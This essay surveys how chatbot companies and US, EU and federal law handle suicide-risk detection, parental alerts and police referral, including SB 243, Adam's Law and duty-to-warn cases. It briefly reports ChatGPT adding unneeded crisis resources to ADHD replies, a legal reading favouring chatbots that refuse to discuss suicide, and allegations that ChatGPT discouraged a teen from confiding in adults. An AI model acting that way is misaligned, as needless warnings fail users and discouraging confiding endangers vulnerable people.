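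*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. A hypothetical example shows how low adoption limits parental alerts. Suppose that 20% of teenagers in danger have a linked parent, the software flags 70% of those teenagers, reviewers approve an alert for 80% of the flags, and 90% of the alerted parents see it in time. Only about 10% of the teenagers in danger would then have a parent who gets a timely alert. Software that flagged every case would raise that figure to 14%, while doubling the number of linked accounts would raise it to 20%.

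### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI has different rules for users who may harm others and users who may harm themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz note that under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to police but could report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

The rule on threats to others came under scrutiny after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged an account belonging to the attacker. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that this was because staff had not found "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had a second account.

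OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria so that staff can refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered the account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) commits the company to notifying police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For people at risk of harming themselves, the policy relies on crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, and alerts to parents or trusted contacts, and does not include police referral.

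There are good reasons for the difference. People can't protect themselves from an attacker they don't know about, so somebody has to warn them or intervene. A police visit to a suicidal user may harm that user, and fear of such visits may stop others from confiding. Calling the police about even one in every 1,000 of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate would also mean about 62,000 calls a year, more than three times the number of cases Meta referred to emergency services in 2025.

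But the lesson about incomplete plans also applies to suicide. People may not reveal their whole plan, so reviewers who wait for every detail will miss some people in immediate danger. Reviewers should accept weaker evidence for alerting a trusted contact than for sending the police, because an alert usually does less harm.

OpenAI's policy on minors is still unclear. Its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), published when it launched parental controls, said the company was working out when to contact police or other emergency services, such as when it detects an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent. Its current guide to parental controls describes no such process and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. This leaves nobody to act if a parent is asleep or has never linked an account. It would be reasonable for OpenAI to make a narrow exception and contact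 emergency services itself when a teenager has said they intend to act within hours and staff have tried more than once to phone a parent. Emails or push notifications sent overnight shouldn't count as attempts to reach a parent.

### Claude, Gemini and Character.AI

Other chatbots mostly leave it to the user to contact help. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic's Claude used a classifier as of February 2026 that displayed a crisis banner when it detected suicide or self-harm. Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, announced in 2024 that certain phrases would trigger a pop-up directing the user to a crisis line. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users directly to human support.

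A banner is better than a redirect because it lets the conversation continue, so the chatbot can still ask about safety and encourage the person to call. Neither alerts anyone else, which avoids the harm of a mistaken alert but doesn't help a user who ignores the number.

Both kinds of alert also depend on the software detecting the danger. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teen accounts and found that the chatbots missed warning signs across a range of mental health conditions.

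Some smaller services act much faster. In the institute's tests of AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, so OpenAI could not easily call every parent whose child its software flags, but it could start with the few cases where its reviewers have already found a serious danger.

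## Laws that require chatbots to detect suicide risk

OpenAI wrote its own rules for alerting parents and trusted contacts, but several US states now regulate part of how a chatbot must respond when a user mentions suicide. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii already require companies to refer such users to a crisis service, and most of the similar laws passed in other states take effect in 2027. These laws set no accuracy standard for detection and rarely require a company to tell anyone except the user. They cover only chatbots, not health-record models, school monitoring software or scans of social media posts.

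### What California's SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for work such as customer service, video game characters that can't discuss mental health, and simple voice assistants.

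This definition depends more on what a chatbot can do than on how it is marketed. Eichen and Leong conclude in *Adam's Law* (2026) that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a broadband trade group has complained that the definition is too broad and recommended New York's instead.

Under SB 243, a company can't offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. These rules protect adult users as well as children.

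The law sets no threshold for the referral. Someone who mentions having hurt themselves ten years ago has arguably expressed self-harm, and can get the same notice as someone who plans to act tonight. The company doesn't have to alert anybody, assign a person to review the message or find out whether the user called. Lawmakers could reasonably require a helpline number without settling how accurate the software must be, because showing the number by mistake usually does little harm.

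Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. It is less clear what counts as a violation. The duty is to maintain a protocol, so a company with a sound one could argue that missing a single user does not break the law. A family could reply that the law requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Even if the family won that argument, it would still have to prove that the lack of a referral caused the injury.

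### What a count of referrals rewards

From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols, and the office will post the data online. The count will be easy to misread. In an invented example, two chatbots each have a million users in a given week, 1,500 of whom express suicidal thoughts, and each chatbot sends notices to 90% of those 1,500.

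| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.9% | 95% |
| Correct notices | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Mistaken notices | about 1,000 | about 49,900 |
| Total reported | about 2,350 | about 51,300 |
| Share of notices that are correct | 57% | 2.6% |

Chatbot B's reported referral total is about 22 times as high, but it reaches no more people in distress. Its operator could raise the total further by showing the same person the notice ten times, since the law counts notices and not people. Companies will have a reason to lower their thresholds if officials or journalists treat a high total as a sign of diligence, and to raise them if it is treated as a sign of a dangerous product.

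The right to sue also encourages companies to show more notices. Suppose a missed referral costs a company $1,000 and a needless one costs it 10 cents because it annoys users. By the rule for acting on a flag, the company would save money by showing the notice whenever the chance of real risk was above about 1 in 10,000. If only one missed case in 100 led to a successful claim, the threshold would be about 1%. Neither threshold accounts for the harm to users, some of whom start ignoring a crisis line number they have seen too often. ChatGPT already adds crisis resources to many replies about ADHD that don't need them.

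An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly. The second count would have been useful because it describes the chatbot's behaviour. That version also required regular independent audits. The final law dropped both counts and the audits, and it bars companies from adding anything to the report beyond the listed items, so a company that measures its error rate will have to publish it elsewhere.

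One of those items could encourage bad practice. Companies must describe their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this requirement favours chatbots that refuse to discuss suicide, but ending the conversation can leave someone alone in a crisis. A company can avoid the problem by reading the phrase as a ban on encouraging suicide.

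### The meaning of "evidence-based"

SB 243 also requires companies to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", without defining the phrase. This requirement is in the section on annual reports, but the reports don't have to include any such measurements. It would have made more sense in the earlier version of the bill, which required the reports to count detections. The requirement has no start date of its own, so it may already apply.

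The evidence for the best-tested instruments doesn't apply to software that guesses from a chatbot conversation how a user would have answered them. Everyone who takes the PHQ-9 answers the same question, item 9, about the previous two weeks, so researchers could compare people's answers with what happened to them later. In an open conversation, the chatbot may never ask about suicide. A user who doesn't mention it hasn't answered "not at all", and one who writes about wanting to die may mean today or ten years ago.

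A company could read the requirement in at least three ways.

| Reading | What the company would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a validated questionnaire | Have the chatbot ask the C-SSRS questions after a warning sign | Untested software still decides whom to ask |
| Test the software | Compare its flags with clinicians' judgements of real conversations | The law sets no pass mark |
| Rely on published research | Build a classifier around known warning signs | Nobody knows how often it is wrong |

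The most sensible reading is that a company must test its software, because testing produces evidence about the method the company actually uses. Ash's makers did roughly this when they had clinicians read a random sample of conversations. Relying on published research would cost the least, and the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson doubts that companies can know what will satisfy regulators. She knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict, outside clinical settings, whether someone intends to harm themselves. Her standard is stricter than that of SB 243, which requires companies to measure what people are thinking now, not predict what they will do.

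Hanson's point about passive ideation is stronger. In the pilot studies she describes, language models responded well to explicit statements but inconsistently to vague ones. When a user mentioned wondering about death, one model treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. She argues that such misses will make companies' reports inaccurate. California's count will still be accurate, because a company knows how many notices it sent, but it will be a poor measure of how many users were suicidal.

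Hanson also warns of a conflict with privacy law. Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of health information that a company has inferred, and a suicide flag is an inference about health. Training better software requires real conversations, but removing details that could identify the writers also removes context that the software needs. People who refuse or withdraw consent may be the ones whose language would be most useful for training. The conflict is milder for a simple referral, since a company can score a message, show the helpline and delete the score. Detecting a change over several months is harder to do privately because the company must keep a record.

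### Adam's Law and notice to parents

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that lets children use its chatbot must promptly refer them to a crisis service when needed.

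If the company determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must take at least one further step. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would risk serious harm to the child. If it notifies a parent, it must tell the child. Or it can give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar helpline. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them offer the helpline connection instead.

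The exception for dangerous homes would protect a child like the 14-year-old with a violent father in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, if the company knew about the danger. Letting companies choose between notifying a parent and offering a helpline is sensible for the same reason. But a company that notifies a parent must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, whereas one that offers the helpline must keep them only if it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a small incentive to choose the helpline.

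The duty also begins only when the company "determines" that a threat exists. The law doesn't require a human reviewer or specify what evidence is enough, so a company that rarely finds a threat will rarely have to act. Independent audits might expose this, but the first aren't due until 2029 for existing chatbots, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

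Adam's Law requires companies to turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for children, except for information needed to keep the child safe. A company could therefore keep a running total of a child's self-harm flags, which might have revealed the pattern in Raine's messages. The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult, as Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did.

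Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue for damages. OpenAI supported the law. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, calling its requirements too prescriptive, according to the California State Assembly.

### New York and the laws of 2026

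New York's first AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to users' statements about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. New York's wording is clearer than California's because it explicitly requires detection and allows for reasonable efforts that sometimes fail. However, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and users can't sue under it, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

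The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Most have not become law. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 states that had acted by September require companies to detect suicidal or self-harm statements and refer the user to help. The table shows which states go further or have unusual rules.

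| Law | In force in December 2026? | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Yes | "Reasonable efforts" to detect |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Yearly count of referrals from July 2027 |
| Hawaii | Yes | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation |
| Connecticut | Accounts differ | Clinical best practices in the response |
| Oregon | No, 2027 | Further intervention if the user remains suicidal |
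| Colorado and Georgia | No, 2027 | Escalation for repeated or severe signs |
| California, Adam's Law | No, mostly July 2027 | Notice to a parent or direct link to a helpline |
| New York, second law | No, January 2027 | Ban on 12 unsafe features for minors |

The laws in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Washington also start in 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026 as the start date for Connecticut, while Tobey and colleagues give 2027. Oregon and Washington, like California, let individuals sue.

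No state appears to require companies to call emergency services, notify an adult user's chosen contact, or have a person review flags. Oregon's law comes closest to addressing what happened to Raine, who repeatedly saw helpline messages. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot should intervene further. The law doesn't necessarily involve another person, since a company could comply by having the chatbot ask what makes it hard to call a helpline.

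New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, mainly restricts what chatbots can do with children. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that the law bans features that encourage self-harm or pretend to be human, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's mental health. If the ban on keeping this information has no exception for safety, it could prevent the kind of running total that California allows. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the law described the banned behaviours broadly and left them somewhat undefined.

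### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has not set a national standard. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes one bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, impose a break after three hours of uninterrupted use, and include mental health safeguards. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, would require companies to tell a parent immediately about any interaction involving suicidal ideation on a child's account.

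That is a much lower threshold than California's standard of an imminent threat. In the Missouri survey, more than one pupil in ten had seriously considered suicide, so many parents could receive an alert. Some teenagers would get help they needed, but others would learn not to mention suicide. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and what they tell parents. It used its power to study industries, which it can do without suspecting a violation. The answers could show how often these companies' flags are right, if the FTC asks for error rates and publishes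 them.

States have also used consumer protection law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such laws are well suited to false promises, so a company that advertises alerts to parents but seldom sends them could face a claim even where no law requires the alerts.

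### When a screening tool is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression meets that definition. A general-purpose chatbot that shows a helpline number probably doesn't, because its maker doesn't offer it as health care. As a result, a company that makes modest claims about its screening can avoid a review that a competitor making stronger claims must pass, even if both use the same classifier.

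Federal law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital might claim this exemption for a model like Vanderbilt's, although a clinician can't easily check how hundreds of decision trees produced a score. The exemption doesn't cover chatbots that deal directly with the public.

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. It considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then versions available without a prescription or to younger patients. The FDA had not authorised any such device at the time. The committee can only advise, and its meeting created no new rules for general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support, which generally gave developers more room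 to stay outside device regulation.

Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device. A company whose chatbot gives a child the C-SSRS to meet the requirement for evidence-based methods might therefore have to show that asking the questions isn't a diagnosis. It has a good argument, since school staff and crisis volunteers without medical training can ask them too, but the state should say explicitly that asking them isn't a diagnosis.

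Regulating every chatbot as a medical device would at least force companies to produce evidence. It might also lead them to remove their screening, if the screening brought them under the FDA's authority. The FDA could avoid this by requiring clinical evidence for claims to assess or treat patients, but not for simple referrals.

### Health data and emotion recognition in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to mental health data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this kind of protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a suicide-risk score attached to an account very probably qualifies. A company needs the user's explicit consent to process such data, unless one of a few exceptions applies. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover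 an emergency call about a user who has stopped responding, but it doesn't justify screening every adult who opens the app.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The definition covers software that detects distress in a user's voice, but not software that analyses only the words of a message. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could therefore scan essays for suicidal thoughts without breaching the ban, though it would still have to comply with data protection law.

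This distinction between text and voice is a poor guide to how intrusive a system is. Sophie Rottenberg's 1,800 pages of conversation revealed far more about her than a recording of her voice would have. In practice, health data rules do more to protect people who type to a chatbot.

### Whether detection creates a duty to act

None of these laws settles whether a company that knows someone is in danger must do more than refer them. The usual comparison is with a therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to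 someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person.

The *Tarasoff* ruling is a limited precedent for suicide cases. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to require therapists to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, though a therapist could still be liable for careless treatment. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot company could argue that it resembles the pastors more than the psychologist in *Tarasoff*.

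The Massachusetts case *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018) is a closer model. The state's highest court held that a university must take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated plans to do so. The university doesn't have to be the student's therapist, and it can meet the duty by following its own prevention protocol. Its duty rests on its relationship with the student, so the analogy depends on whether a user's relationship with a chatbot company is close enough.

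There is a good moral case that a chatbot company should sometimes offer to connect a user at risk of suicide with a counsellor. A company that designs a chatbot to remember people's troubles and respond warmly invites them to confide in it, and someone who does may put off telling a person who could help. The company's software may be the only thing that has detected the danger, as may have happened with Raine, and making the offer would cost the company little.

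The main objection is that liability could lead companies to report too much or detect too little. If an automated flag counts as knowledge of a risk, a company may alert parents or police about doubtful cases, because the family of someone who died is more likely to sue than a user who had an unwanted visit. If only a human reviewer's knowledge counts, the company can protect itself by employing no reviewers or by detecting less. Some users would also stop confiding. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that US laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients disclosed less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This suggests that a duty to warn can backfire, although differences between states could explain part of the result, and it concerns homicide rather than suicide.

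Lawmakers could reduce both problems by basing liability on whether a company took reasonable care to detect and respond to danger, rather than on what it knew. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard is a start. A company that tested its software and published and followed its protocol could then have some protection from lawsuits over individual missed cases or false alarms.

What the law requires a chatbot to do matters as much as what triggers the requirement. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how crisis organisations train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to seek care and refer them to it. One person they consulted suggested that chatbots could play this role. Requiring this would avoid most of the danger of over-reporting, because nobody else would learn anything unless the user agreed. A duty to notify others is much harder to justify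 when the user is an adult. A California court hearing the coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI may have to consider such a duty before legislators do.
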